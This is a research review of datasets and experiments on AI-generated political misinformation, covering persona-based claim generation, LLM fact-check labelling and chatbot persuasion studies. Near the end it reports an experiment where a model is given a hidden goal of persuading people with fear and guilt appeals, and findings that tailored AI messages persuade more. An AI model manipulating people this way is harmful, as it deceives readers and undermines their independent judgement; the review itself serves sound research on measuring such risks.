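PerDisNews is far smaller than AI-TRAITS and tests whether describing the audience in detail improves the result, which AI-TRAITS does not test. In the second half of 2024, six models (Falcon, GPT-4o, Gemma 2, Llama 3.1, Mistral Nemo and Vicuna) wrote English news articles about six false narratives, three on health and three on politics. The seven target audiences were European conservatives, European liberals, rural residents, urban residents, students, parents and seniors.

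The prompt specified no audience, gave the group's name, or gave the name and a full description. With three for every combination, the total was 6 × 6 × 7 × 3 × 3 = 2,268 articles.

Three LLM judges scored each article from 0 (no personalisation) to 3 (well personalised). A score of 2 meant that the tailoring was forced or illogical, as in an article warning people in high-rise flats about an unrelated danger. When they complied, all the models except Falcon, which was already old by then, mostly wrote well-personalised articles. The detailed descriptions improved the personalisation. Articles for European conservatives scored best, and those for students and urban residents scored worst.

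Five of the researchers rated 109 articles themselves. Their average scores tracked the judges' averages closely, with a rank correlation of 0.76 (1 would mean an identical order). The researchers and the judges agreed 92 percent of the time on whether an article was personalised at all.

This looks much better than the agreement in AI-TRAITS, but the human raters used the same group descriptions that the models received in the detailed prompts, so they were judging how well an article fitted the description. The researchers based those descriptions largely on lists of traits that other language models had produced, and added a politics textbook's definitions for the conservatives and liberals. The researchers themselves call the descriptions stereotypical.

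For ethical reasons, the researchers also decided not to ask members of the groups to rate false articles aimed at them. A high score therefore shows that an article fits a common image of conservatives, but does not show whether conservatives would recognise themselves in it.

The description of seniors, for example, includes a fondness for the past and for nostalgic messages. In AI-TRAITS, the models apparently produced this stereotype without being given it. The prompts contained only the name of a generation, yet words about memory increased more for Baby Boomers than any other category of words did for any audience.

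Personalisation also made the articles slightly harder to identify as machine-written. The PerDisNews study tested three tools that estimate whether a language model wrote a text, not whether the text is true. On average, the tools flagged 90.9 percent of the articles with no specified audience, 89.2 percent of those written for a named group and 87.7 percent of those written from a full description.

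The best tool caught 99.6 percent in all three cases, so the loss came entirely from the two weaker tools. The dataset has no human-written articles, so a tool that flagged everything would score 100 percent.

### How MPCG's partisans sound

MPCG starts from real political claims, so readers can compare the generated claims with the originals, which the two audience datasets do not allow. Chong and colleagues used a classifier trained on tweets to label every claim as negative, neutral or positive. They also estimated how many years of American schooling a reader would need to understand each one. The table combines their sentiment counts over all three rounds and gives the median reading level for the first and last rounds.

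| Source of claim | Negative | Neutral | Positive | Reading level, round 1 | Reading level, round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seed claims | 41% | 52% | 7% | 9.1 (seeds) | |
| Democrat persona | 45% | 31% | 24% | 14.0 | 14.9 |
| Moderate persona | 20% | 57% | 24% | 14.0 | 14.9 |
| Republican persona | 40% | 31% | 29% | 14.4 | 14.6 |

Chong and colleagues emphasise that the two partisan personas produced more negative claims than the Moderate, which stayed mostly neutral. Compared with the seeds, however, the partisans were clearly more negative only in the first round (54 percent for the Democrat and 47 percent for the Republican). By the third round, both were less negative than the seeds.

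The lasting change was toward positive claims, which rose from 7 percent of the seeds to about a quarter of the generated claims, whatever the persona. Fact-checkers may select a lot of attacks, and a model asked for something persuasive and engaging may well turn an attack into a pledge. Either way, the writing model seems to have changed the tone in a way that has little to do with party.

Reading level shows the same thing more starkly. Chong and colleagues used the Flesch-Kincaid grade level, which depends only on the length of sentences and words:

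$$\text{grade} = 0.39 \times \frac{\text{words}}{\text{sentences}} + 11.8 \times \frac{\text{syllables}}{\text{words}} - 15.59$$

The median reading grades for the Democrat, Republican and Moderate personas were never more than 0.4 apart within a round. All three were about five grades above the seeds, which were real claims written at a ninth-grade level, and their text read like a policy brief. A few abstract nouns such as "accountability" and "infrastructure" can raise a 20-word sentence from about grade 10 to grade 14 by increasing its average from 1.5 to 1.85 syllables per word.

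The generated claims were also more predictable than the seeds. Perplexity measures how poorly a language model, here the small 2019 model GPT-2, predicts a text. The median was 57 for the seeds and between 42 and 52 for the personas. The seeds' scores also varied much more, probably because the seeds include clumsy, clipped and eccentric sentences that are rare in the generated claims.

Among the differences between the personas, those in moral vocabulary most resemble the differences between real parties. Moral foundations theory holds that moral judgements rest on a few basic concerns, including care, fairness, loyalty and authority, each with an opposite such as harm or cheating. A classifier scored every claim for ten of these concerns and opposites. The Democrat persona scored highest on fairness (0.264) and care (0.183), and the Republican persona on authority (0.106). Chong and colleagues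 note that this pattern matches psychological research on American liberals and conservatives.

The reported results include only the top scorer for each concern, which hides how far behind the others were. Some of the leads mean little. The Moderate persona came first on loyalty with a score of 0.018, which is weak support for the suggestion that it was using loyalty to calm things down. The instructions may also have affected the results. The Democrat's description includes a belief that the political system "unfairly favors powerful interests", so a model that writes about fairness in that role may just be following its instructions.

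The emotional tone of a "liberal" or "conservative" model seems to depend heavily on the model, the task and the topics. *An Empirical Study of Collective Behaviors and Social Dynamics* (2026) examined posts from a social network whose users are language-model agents. The conservative posts contained more anger, disgust and fear, and the liberal posts more optimism and joy. In MPCG, by contrast, the Democrat was slightly more negative than the Republican.

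### Real political voices or stereotypes

Chong and colleagues based their two partisan personas on Wikipedia's summary of the Pew Research Center's 2021 typology of American voters, combined with dictionary definitions. They acknowledge that the typology may be out of date and does not apply outside the United States.

A larger problem is that MPCG's role descriptions combine groups that Pew had separated because members of each party's coalition disagree. The Democrat is both an older voter who wants a stronger military and a younger one who wants to shrink it. The Republican opposes legal abortion in one paragraph and supports it in another. No voter holds all these views, so the model has to choose among them or fall back on what the word "Republican" usually suggests.

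The second seems more likely, because removing the descriptions in the ablation barely changed how consistent the claims were with their personas. The Moderate's description is even stranger, since it includes people who avoid extremes, people who are uninformed and people who are secretly partisan.

A model can get high ratings for staying in character by imitating a stereotype, so a better test compares it with the actual people it is meant to imitate. Nudo, Pandolfo and colleagues (2025) did this in *Generative Exaggeration in LLM Social Agents*, using 1,186 users of X who had discussed the 2024 US presidential election. Six models from the Gemini, Mistral and DeepSeek families replied to the same posts as the users. In one condition, the model received only a score for the user's political leaning. In the other, it received the user's profile and 30 past posts.

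With the score alone, the models were often not partisan enough. When imitating Republicans, for example, DeepSeek wrote pro-Republican replies about 45 percent of the time. With past posts to imitate, it did so 95 percent of the time. Its imitations of politically neutral users also became too partisan, with the neutral share of their replies falling from 71 to 13 percent. Real partisans write plenty of posts that take no side, so a model that makes every reply partisan matches a user's politics but doesn't imitate the user accurately.

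The style was also exaggerated. About 13 percent of the human posts contained an emoji and 4 percent a hashtag, while Mistral used them in around half of its replies. The rainbow emoji appeared almost 20 times as often in DeepSeek's Democratic replies as in real ones. Nudo and colleagues found that the models caricatured users on both sides, but right-leaning users more. They attribute this to training that favours striking political words, which is plausible, but they didn't test it.

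*Examining Alignment of Large Language Models through Representative Heuristics* (2025) also found exaggeration when it compared models' guesses about the average Democrat and Republican with real survey answers. The models exaggerated the distance between the parties more than people do when asked to guess. The notable exception was Llama 3 8B, a close relative of the Llama 3.1 8B version that wrote MPCG's claims, so some findings about caricature may not apply to MPCG.

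Newer work finds similar distortions:

- *Latent-Predisposition Personas for Heterogeneous and Reliable LLM Survey Simulation* (2026) reports that simulated publics are more polarised than real ones and vary too little within each party. Adding random noise to the answers does not help, but giving each simulated person stable differences from others in the same party does.
- *Validating LLM-generated political networks with survey-reported partisan exposure* (2026) asked how many Democrats and Republicans people have around them. Two Llama models and a large Qwen model gave Democratic voters too much contact with Democrats and Republican voters too little. Larger models were no better.
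- Proma, Druckman and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Emulate Human Belief Dynamics?*, gave 12 models the demographic and personality profiles of 341 real people and asked for their beliefs about immigration and about oil and fuel. The best correlation with the individuals' own answers was 0.31. Such thin profiles may not allow anyone to do much better, but 11 of the 12 models were also more easily swayed by other people's opinions than the participants were.

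The exaggeration may come from statements in the persona about its party, its vote, and the public figures and groups it loves or hates. In *From Caricature to Collective Artifact*, Michailidis, Törnberg and Santos (2026) built personas from a US election survey and let up to 500 of them post, share and follow each other on a simulated version of Twitter. With full personas, the network split almost completely along party lines. When they removed those statements but kept each persona's ideology and the issues it considered important, ties across party lines rose towards the levels in real Twitter networks.

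Michailidis and colleagues suggest that the cause is salience. A survey records people's positions but not how much they care about them, whereas a model treats every line of a persona as an instruction that always applies. Adding hobbies and tastes to the personas did not reduce the polarisation. If the salience explanation is right, MPCG's personas have the problem severely, since they contain only politics. A real Orchard supporter might pass on news of the library closure because she wants to return a book, but the persona can pass it on only for political reasons.

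Personas can also distort which messages a simulated partisan accepts. In *Political Persuasion and Endorsement in Large Language Models*, Antelmi, Galdeman and colleagues (2026) had six open-weight models rate how likely they were to endorse tweets about the war in Ukraine, on a scale from 1 to 5. Left- and right-leaning personas gave ordinary tweets almost the same average rating, 3.36 and 3.43. For tweets containing slogans, name-calling, loaded language or appeals to fear, the left-leaning average fell to 2.41, while the right-leaning average stayed at 3.43. The gap was smaller for extracts from news articles.

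That experiment had no human comparison, and the tweets with propaganda techniques may have differed in other ways, such as which side they favoured. In *Images Amplify Misinformation Sharing in Vision-Language Models*, Plebe, Douglas and colleagues (2025) report a related asymmetry, in which models with a Republican persona were about as willing to share false news as true news. These two results are not evidence about actual conservatives, but they suggest that a dataset built with such personas could attribute more falsehood to one party simply because the model associates that party with falsehood.

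There is also evidence that models learn how real politicians of each party talk. In *The Amplifying Mirror* (2026), Tam examined a language model's internal activity while it processed 190,491 tweets by members of the US Congress. Given a random Republican tweet and a random Democratic one, a single direction in that activity ranked them correctly about 94 percent of the time. Strengthening or removing that component shifted what the model wrote. But members of Congress are professional partisans, and a signal that separates two groups well consists of what they have least in common. A model that relies on this signal when told to write as a Republican would probably produce text that is recognisable but overdone.

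### Whether propaganda needs realistic partisans

Defenders of these datasets can reply that propaganda is full of stereotypes too. Someone paid to pose as an angry conservative only needs to be taken for one, even if the portrayal is inaccurate, and someone writing for pensioners will probably use nostalgia. The PerDisNews team partly copied this approach by asking models to think like a political marketing specialist when generating its group descriptions. A propagandist who used the same language models would also get the same caricatures, so the dataset would fairly represent the propaganda they produced.

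This is a good defence of PerDisNews and AI-TRAITS, which set out to show what models would write for someone with bad intentions. It is weaker for MPCG, which is meant to imitate people passing a claim on. Most of those people are not propagandists, so a caricature makes the imitation inaccurate.

Even for propaganda, the reply holds only if human propagandists and language models exaggerate in the same way. Leite and colleagues cite a 2024 comparison of false claims about the war in Ukraine that gives some reason to doubt that they do. The human-written claims contained more numbers, personal pronouns and specific names, while those by GPT-3.5 were longer, more formal and vaguer about who had done what. MPCG's policy-brief style resembles that of the GPT-3.5 claims. Researchers could test the reply directly by giving models the personas a known influence campaign used and comparing their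 output with the campaign's archived posts.

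## What the fact-checking label does and how reliable it is

Researchers building a dataset use veracity labels to choose and sort the source material, to tell the model what kind of claim to write, and to rate the claim afterwards. In MPCG, Chong and colleagues used labels for sorting and rating but did not give the writing model a target label. They picked equal numbers of True, Half True and False seeds, and gave the model that split the articles PolitiFact's rating of each one.

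### Asking a model for a true or false claim

Choi and Ferrara (2024), in *FACT-GPT*, wanted software that could spot new posts repeating a claim that fact-checkers had already debunked. For each of 1,225 false claims about COVID-19, they had GPT-4, GPT-3.5 Turbo and Llama 2 each write a tweet that supported the claim, one that was neutral and one that contradicted it. Training on GPT-4's tweets raised a small Llama 2 model's accuracy on real tweets from 40 to 73 percent, ahead of GPT-4 itself at 63 percent. These models are old now, but the method is appealing because the instruction supplies the label, so nobody has to read the tweet to label it.

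That label records how a tweet relates to the debunked claim, not whether the tweet is true. Suppose Tarnwick library closed temporarily, and the debunked claim is that it has closed for good. A tweet saying "The library never closed" contradicts that claim but is also false.

A model may also fail to write what it was instructed to. In *Beyond Translation*, Chung, Cobo and Serna (2025) had Mistral 7B, a small open-weight model, write claims in English, Spanish and German that sentences from Wikipedia supported, refuted or left open. Mistral then graded its own claims, and the team kept only those that it placed in the intended class and scored above 3 out of 5 for quality and for making sense on their own. A second model, trained to judge whether one text follows from another, classified the remaining claims, and the team dropped any that it did not place in the intended class.

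| Target | Claims left after Mistral's own check | Claims left after the second model's check | Share kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supported | 1,223,835 | 732,396 | 60% |
| Refuted | 1,186,880 | 421,488 | 36% |
| Not enough information | 1,432,585 | 1,121,641 | 78% |

Nearly two-thirds of the claims meant to contradict their source failed the second check, although Mistral had confirmed that they contradicted it. Some of them probably did, because the second model makes mistakes too. Still, the instruction used to generate a claim is a poor substitute for a checked label. The filter probably also makes the dataset easier, since the false claims that pass it are the ones a fairly small model can recognise as false.

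MPCG's writing model had no target to miss, but its claims therefore arrived without labels, and everything depends on the rating afterwards.

### Turning six ratings into three

MPCG's labels are coarser than PolitiFact's, and other researchers merge PolitiFact's ratings differently. *Is Fact-Checking Politically Neutral?* (Chuai, Zhao and colleagues, 2025), a study of which politicians appear in fact-checked statements, uses only two classes.

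| PolitiFact's rating | Label in MPCG | Label in Chuai and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| True | True | True |
| Mostly True | Half True | True |
| Half True | Half True | False |
| Mostly False | False | False |
| False | False | False |
| Pants on Fire | False | False |

In the 22,408 articles that Chong and colleagues collected, 10 percent of the claims count as True under MPCG's scheme and 24 percent under the other scheme. Chuai and colleagues repeated their analysis without the mixed ratings and reached the same conclusions.

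Almost half of MPCG's Half True articles (3,187 of 6,618) were originally rated Mostly True, PolitiFact's rating for accurate statements that need some clarification, so a slightly imprecise budget figure gets the same label as a carefully misleading one. The False class includes both pure inventions and claims that contain some truth but ignore critical facts.

Merging the labels loses the most detail in the middle of the scale. If one editor rates the candidate's claim about library visits Half True and another rates it Mostly False, they are only one step apart on PolitiFact's scale. After the merger, the first rating stays Half True but the second becomes False, the same label that an invented story about the mayor secretly selling the building would get.

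The labelling rules also differ slightly between the seeds and the generated claims. Every Mostly False seed counts as False, but the labelling instructions for generated claims define Half True as a partly true statement, particularly one used "deliberately" to mislead. A Mostly False claim contains some truth by definition, so the labelling model could reasonably call a new one Half True. The word "deliberately" also raises the question of intent, which a model cannot determine from a single sentence.

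### How MPCG labels a new claim

The labelling model is Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which has 8 billion weights. It receives the new claim and the evidence half of the seed's fact-check. It first identifies which parts of the claim the evidence supports or contradicts and notes any missing context. It then gives each of the three labels a confidence score and reports the highest-scoring label with a short reason.

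Chong and colleagues reused PolitiFact's evidence so that only the claim would change between tests. But PolitiFact's journalists gathered that evidence to check the original claim, and it may not settle a reworded one. The Tarnwick evidence consists of the repair contract and the monthly visitor counts. That is enough to judge "This mayor raised library spending by 60 percent in a single year", because the contract shows where the money went. A Harbour persona could also write "Our library now serves more children than any other in the county". Neither document covers children or other libraries, yet the model must choose True, Half True or False because it has no option for insufficient evidence.

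This can happen often even when researchers look for evidence on each claim separately. In *Rethinking the Evaluation of LLM Fact-Checkers*, Niwa, Yamada and colleagues (2026) took 1,913 claims from language models' answers to questions about misleading posts on Japanese social media. They searched the web for each claim and gave three professional annotators an average of nine pages per claim. The annotators could not settle 29.2 percent of the claims from those pages, and another 9.1 percent were opinions or other statements that cannot be true or false. MPCG's claims stay close to their seeds, which helps, but nobody searched for evidence about the new wording.

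Adding a fourth label would only partly solve the problem. DeVerna and colleagues let models answer "Not enough information", but the models typically chose that answer for fewer than 10 percent of claims. That choice was frequently wrong, and the models often rated claims even when the right fact-check was missing.

Whether a claim is true can also depend on the date, as "The library is closed" can be true in June and false in November. Niwa and colleagues attach a date to every label. MPCG's prompts give the labelling model no date for the new claim, even though the fact-checks span many years.

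The tool rated 231 of 300 MPCG claims as checkable, but 203 of those needed a web search, which the labelling model could not do. This is another reason to doubt the labels, although PolitiFact's evidence may sometimes have contained what a search would have found. The tool did not rate the other 69 claims as checkable, but they received labels anyway. If the sample is typical, about 2,300 of the 10,170 claims have a veracity label despite being uncheckable by the tool's standard. This estimate is rough because the sample came from only 20 articles.

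Some of the difficulty in labeling comes from claims that include opinions. The sample item in Chong and colleagues' questionnaire for human raters claims that Rhode Islanders deserve an honest vote on same-sex marriage instead of flawed polls. A fact-checker can investigate whether the polls were flawed, but not what people deserve. The raters still had to choose one of the three labels.

Chong and colleagues compared people's labels with those of GPT-4o-mini, which is not the model that labelled the dataset. Thirty graduates labelled 363 claims, and their answers were distributed much like GPT-4o-mini's, although the graduates chose False almost twice as often (48 times against 25).

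The paper's detector tests indirectly check the dataset's labels. GPT-4o-mini received the generated claims, the same evidence and a short prompt asking for one of the three labels. Its macro-F1 against the dataset's labels was between 41 and 43 out of 100 in each round. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which had assigned those labels, scored only 43 to 46 with the short prompt. Random guessing would score about 33 at best.

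The most worrying result in the paper is that the label changes easily with the prompt. This makes it weak evidence of whether a claim is true, and a detector scored against it can be marked wrong when it is correct. Some of the disagreement between labels may be chance, because the team ran Llama at a setting that makes its answers vary.

Llama's labels for the 678 seeds can be checked against PolitiFact's independent ratings. Llama matched the merged rating 62 percent of the time with the short prompt, and 55 percent with a longer one that added definitions and asked for a detailed explanation. It probably does worse on the generated claims, because the evidence fits them less well.

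Human labels for all 10,170 claims in the dataset would have cost about $76,000, at the rate of about $7.50 per claim that Niwa and colleagues paid. But a sample of 500 would cost less than $4,000 and would be large enough to estimate how often the labelling model is wrong.

### How well models reproduce PolitiFact's ratings

Larger models do better at this task, but the information available to them matters more. DeVerna and colleagues tested 15 models from 2024 and early 2025 on 6,137 claims, using all six of PolitiFact's ratings. Some models could search the web. In a second condition, every model also received summaries of PolitiFact articles that a program had picked from a database of more than 24,000. The table gives macro-F1 for a selection of the models.

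| Model | No summaries | Six summaries |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.14 | 0.38 |
| Llama 3.2 11B | 0.15 | 0.64 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.23 | 0.89 |
| GPT-4o | 0.26 | 0.90 |
| DeepSeek-R1 (reasoning) | 0.31 | 0.89 |
| o1 (reasoning) | 0.38 | 0.91 |
| GPT-4o mini with web search | 0.57 | 0.81 |
| GPT-4o with web search | 0.76 | 0.92 |

Reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, showed little improvement. Web search greatly improved GPT-4o's results, but 46 percent of its answers linked to the PolitiFact article that contained the rating. Google's Gemini models scored slightly lower with search and rarely cited anything.

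The scores with summaries need even more caution, because every summary ended with PolitiFact's verdict. The program included the right summary 98 percent of the time, so a score of 0.90 mostly shows that a model can recognise the relevant summary and copy the rating. DeVerna and colleagues conclude that models are limited more by a lack of access to the right information than by an inability to reason about it. That may be true, but this test cannot establish it because the summaries contained the answers.

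Small models often failed even to copy a verdict they were given. Llama 3.2 11B, which is from the same family as MPCG's labelling model and somewhat larger, scored only 0.64 even though its input almost always included the correct verdict.

MPCG's test on the seeds gives a better idea of how useful evidence is without the verdict. In that test, GPT-4o-mini scored 68 out of 100 with the short prompt, choosing from only three labels.

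Niwa and colleagues tested newer models, again without showing them a fact-checker's verdict. The labels were Supported, Refuted and Not Enough Information.

| What the model received | Four open models (8 to 12 billion weights) | GPT-5.1 | Claude Sonnet 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claim only | 0.44–0.49 | 0.55 | 0.60 |
| Claim and the deciding passage | 0.69–0.75 | 0.77 | 0.75 |
| Claim and extracts from up to ten pages | 0.46–0.62 | 0.70 | 0.71 |

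Small models can nearly match large ones when they are given the passage that settles a claim, but they fall behind when they have to find it themselves. MPCG's labelling model has to find the relevant part of the evidence, if there is one, so its small size is a handicap. Stronger models than GPT-5.1 and Sonnet 5 were already available in late 2026, so these scores are not an upper limit.

The same experiment supports Chong and colleagues' choice to give MPCG's labelling model only the claim and the evidence, without the persona's reasoning or the claim's stated purpose. When Niwa and colleagues added the question and the full answer from which a claim came, the share of claims that one of the open models labelled Supported rose from 54 to 93 percent. The persona's reasoning or the claim's stated purpose might sway MPCG's labelling model in a similar way.

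Researchers also use weaker labelling models to reduce costs. For *Community-based fact-checking does not detectably reduce subsequent misleading posting by corrected users* (2026), GPT-5.4 and the cheaper GPT-5.4 mini scored 2,159 PolitiFact-rated claims for how misleading they were. Both models' average scores rose as PolitiFact's ratings went from True to False. GPT-5.4 separated the extremes well, averaging 0.37 for True claims and 0.90 for False ones. The mini version averaged 0.66 and 0.92, so it treated even true claims as fairly misleading. The researchers used the mini version for their large-scale analysis because it was faster and cheaper.

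### Whether fact-checkers treat the parties evenly

All the comparisons with PolitiFact treat its ratings as correct. Conservative critics have objected that PolitiFact checks Republicans more often than Democrats and rates them more harshly. Poynter, which owns PolitiFact, traces the complaint to at least 2011, when The Weekly Standard accused the site of selection bias.

The critics rely mainly on counts of ratings. *Zero Lies! So Far in 2026, PolitiFact Implies the Democrats NEVER Mangle* (2026), published by NewsBusters, a site that monitors the media for liberal bias, reports that in the first quarter of 2026 PolitiFact rated 22 of 32 statements by Republican officials Mostly False or worse, and none of 11 by Democrats. A column in Jewish World Review puts the shares for the first half of the year at 71 percent for Republicans and 31 percent for Democrats. In May and June alone, 8 of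 16 statements by Democrats were rated Mostly False or worse. The Democrats' share rose from zero to half within months, so it is too unstable to prove much, although the gap between the parties remained.

PolitiFact accepts that it does not check both parties equally often. A column in The Daily Signal counted 68 checks of Republicans and 23 of Democrats in the first five months of 2025. The column quotes PolitiFact's audience chief, Ellen Hine, who explained that the site more often checks the party in power and people who repeatedly make attention-getting or misleading statements. PolitiFact also rejects balancing its ratings by party, because it thinks each statement should be judged on its own evidence.

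*Fact checks focus on famous politicians not partisans*, a study in PNAS Nexus, provides the best evidence that fact-checkers do not choose claims by party. It examined how often they checked each member of Congress from 2018 to 2021. Prominent politicians received more checks, but Republicans did not receive more than Democrats. The critics' counts are weaker evidence because they do not account for prominence. However, the study does not cover presidents, and The Daily Signal counts 1,124 PolitiFact checks of Donald Trump alone.

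In the preprint *Is Fact-Checking Politically Neutral?* (2023), Chuai and colleagues analysed 35,014 statements that PolitiFact and another fact-checking site, Snopes, had checked between 2008 and 2023. They found that the odds of mentioning a Democrat were 88 percent higher for false statements than for true ones, while the odds of mentioning a Republican were 26.5 percent lower. They also found that false statements leaned more pro-Republican than true ones, and that PolitiFact's statements alone gave consistent results. Where they could identify a politician as the speaker of a PolitiFact statement, 8,053 statements came from Republicans and 5,640 from Democrats.

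As Chuai and colleagues point out, this does not necessarily mean the fact-checkers are biased. People on the right may produce more of the false claims that spread widely enough to deserve a check. Telling these explanations apart would require a representative sample of all misinformation in circulation, which nobody has.

These studies also don't show whether PolitiFact would rate the same statement differently if it came from the other party. Researchers could test this by disguising the speakers and parties in a set of statements and having fact-checkers rate the statements from the same evidence.

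Whatever its cause, the pattern is a problem for someone building a dataset, because a detector trained on the archive could learn to rate claims that mention a Democrat as more likely to be false, and then miss false claims about Republicans. Chong and colleagues balanced their seeds by rating, but not by the speaker's party or the politicians mentioned.

Chong and colleagues had each persona write the same number of claims, 3,390, but this may not remove the imbalance. If PolitiFact gathered evidence to rebut a Republican's claim, that evidence is more likely to contradict a Republican persona who repeats the claim than a Democrat persona who disputes it. The Republican persona could therefore collect more False labels because of which claims PolitiFact had checked. The paper does not break down the labels by persona and by the seed speaker's party, which would show whether this happened.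 Without that breakdown, MPCG's labels are not a sound basis for comparing how often the two parties' supporters distort the facts.

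## Whether the generated claims persuade people

A reader may reject a False claim but believe a Half True one, so veracity labels do not measure how much harm a dataset's claims could do. Chong and colleagues asked MPCG's writing model for persuasive claims, and Leite and colleagues write that tailoring makes a text's rhetoric more persuasive, but neither team tested whether the texts changed readers' minds. Other researchers have run large experiments on machine-written political text, but mostly with articles or conversations much longer than an MPCG claim.

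### Four meanings of "persuasive"

The Orchard supporter claims that Tarnwick spent 60 percent more on its library last year and that visits fell by more than half. Researchers might call this claim persuasive in any of four senses.

| Meaning | What researchers measure | In Tarnwick |
|---|---|---|
| It contains rhetorical techniques | Slogans, name-calling, appeals to fear and so on | The claim has none |
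| People rate it convincing | Scores for persuasiveness or credibility | A reader gives it 4 out of 5 |
| People believe it | Whether readers accept the claim, or its message, as true | A reader now thinks residents have lost interest in the library |
| It changes attitudes or votes | Opinions and actions, compared with those of people who did not read it | A reader turns against the mayor |

A resident who already dislikes the mayor could rate the claim highly and believe it without changing her vote, because she was never going to vote for the mayor or the mayor's successor. Another resident might believe the claim and still decide that libraries are worth the money.

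AI-TRAITS has no evidence on whether the generated claims persuade people, since software counted the persuasion techniques in them and the human annotators checked for refusals and tailoring. In MPCG, 30 graduates rated the claims for role consistency, relevance, fluency and factuality. The factuality label is the closest to a measure of belief, but Chong and colleagues used it to find out whether the claims were true, not whether they fooled anyone.

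Counting the manipulative techniques a model uses is a poor way to predict whether it persuades people. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) reports nine experiments with 10,101 people in Britain, the United States and India. In the political experiments, participants either discussed a policy with Google's Gemini 3 Pro for at least five turns or read cards that argued for one side. In two conditions, the model had a hidden goal of winning the participant over. The researchers told it to use manipulative tactics, such as appeals to fear or guilt, in one condition and not to deceive or invent misinformation in the other.

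An LLM judge found manipulative tactics in 30.3 percent of the replies in the first condition and 8.8 percent in the second. Both conditions changed beliefs about policy more often than the cards did, and they did not differ significantly from each other. Beliefs changed less in conversations that contained appeals to fear or guilt, and more in those that disparaged another group. These are correlations, and a model may well appeal to guilt when a participant is already resisting. Still, Leite and colleagues included appeals to fear among the 11 techniques they counted as signs of persuasiveness.

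The experiments also showed a gap between opinions and actions. People who had talked to the model about a policy were more willing to sign a petition than people who had read a card, but not significantly more willing to donate part of a bonus of about three dollars to a group campaigning for the same cause.

### Articles, tweets and headlines

*How persuasive is AI-generated propaganda?* (Goldstein, Chao and colleagues, 2024) is the best-known test of machine-written propaganda. The researchers took six articles of 151 to 308 words from covert campaigns that were probably linked to Iran or Russia, and had GPT-3, an OpenAI model from 2020, write three articles on each topic. In December 2021, 8,221 American adults said how much they agreed with each article's main point, which was often false or debatable. Each person read an article on each of two topics before answering, and nothing on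 the other four.

| What respondents read | Share who agreed |
|---|---|
| Nothing on the topic | 24.4% |
| GPT-3's articles | 43.5% |
| GPT-3's articles, without two that missed the point | 45.6% |
| GPT-3's articles, from better-written instructions | 46.4% |
| The original propaganda | 47.4% |

An old model therefore came within four points of real propaganda, and a little human help closed most of the gap. Goldstein and colleagues report 52.7 percent for the best of the three articles written on each topic from the improved instructions. That figure is probably too high, because they used the same survey answers to choose the best articles and to calculate the result. A propagandist would have to choose articles before seeing how readers responded.

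Only 38.7 percent of respondents found the original propaganda trustworthy, fewer than agreed with its main point after reading it. People can evidently take a belief from a source they don't trust. The study's design helps explain the very large rise of 19 or 23 points in agreement. The topics were foreign affairs that most people had no firm opinion on, respondents had just read a whole article making the point, and the survey asked about that point immediately. Some may have been reporting what they had read more than what they would believe a week later.

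*Large language models can consistently generate high-quality content for election disinformation operations* summarises the closest evidence on very short text, an experiment by Spitale and colleagues. They showed 697 people in five English-speaking countries true and false tweets, some written by real users and some by GPT-3. Participants could not tell the users' tweets from GPT-3's. They recognised false tweets slightly more often when a person had written them (a score of 0.92) than when GPT-3 had (0.89). The difference is statistically significant but amounts to about three tweets in a hundred.

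In *Generative AI in the Era of "Alternative Facts"*, a January 2024 draft, Gabriel, Lyu and colleagues had GPT-4 write headlines promoting well-known conspiracy theories and mixed them with real news and human-written misinformation. American workers recruited through Amazon's Mechanical Turk correctly labelled 82 percent of the real news, but only 32 percent of the human-written misinformation and 36 percent of GPT-4's.

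People caught about nine in ten false items in one experiment and about one in three in the other. The choice of items, participants and answer options can apparently matter far more than whether a machine wrote the items. Neither figure is a reliable estimate of how often readers would believe MPCG's claims.

### Conversations and advertisements

The largest experiments measure how conversations with chatbots change political attitudes. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), which later appeared in *Science*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues had 76,977 British adults discuss one of 707 political issues with one of 19 models. Participants rated their agreement with a political opinion from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation. The average effect was 9.4 points relative to a control group that had no persuasive conversation.

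A month after talking to GPT-4o, participants retained between 36 and 42 percent of their initial change in opinion. In two conditions, people read a 200-word message by GPT-4o or GPT-4.5 instead of talking to the model. The conversations changed opinions 41 and 52 percent more than the messages did. These figures imply that the messages alone moved opinions by about 7 points.

*Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) compared chatbots with the kind of campaign advertisements voters already see, in two experiments on 19,145 people. In August 2025, four models argued for letting immigrants without legal status pay the lower college fees charged to state residents. They raised support by an average of 20.3 percentage points over a group that watched an unrelated video, while a real advocate's video of 30 to 60 seconds raised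 it by 13.5 points.

On the minimum wage, the models' persuasive effect was 13.6 points. A technical fault made the survey show a blank page instead of the advertisement, so Chen and colleagues used a result from an earlier study. That result was 9.7 points, or 5.9 after they adjusted for differences between the two groups of participants. Both figures are below the models' average.

A second experiment tested newer models, available by November 2025. Claude Sonnet 4.5 moved 18.7 percent of participants, GPT-5 15.6 percent, Gemini 3 14.7 percent and Grok 4 11.8 percent. This experiment did not include advertisements for comparison.

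The comparison with advertisements also doesn't separate the effect of the writer from the effect of the format. A typical conversation in August had seven turns and more than 600 words from the chatbot, while the video lasted at most a minute. A fairer test of machine-written text would compare a model's 30-second script with a consultant's. The finding that chatbots persuade people more than advertisements do is good evidence about chatbots, but it implies little about a dataset of single sentences.

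The 20-point effects also can't be read as twice the size of Hackenburg and colleagues' 9.4, because the two figures measure persuasion differently. Chen and colleagues counted anyone who ended up supporting the model's position as persuaded, even if they had only moved from "neither agree nor disagree" to "somewhat agree". On a 0 to 100 scale, the same shift would be much smaller than 100 points.

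### The dispute over tailoring

AI-TRAITS and PerDisNews were created out of concern that false stories are more persuasive when a model adapts them to the reader. Some experiments support this concern. In *The potential of generative AI for personalized persuasion at scale*, Matz, Teeny and colleagues (2024) had ChatGPT write messages to match people's psychological profiles. Across seven small studies with 1,788 participants in total, the matched messages were significantly more influential than non-personalised ones.

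In *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4* (2025), Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues had 900 people hold short debates with either another person or GPT-4. Some opponents received demographic details about the participant. When GPT-4 had these details, the odds that a participant agreed more with the opponent after the debate were 81.2 percent higher than with a human opponent.

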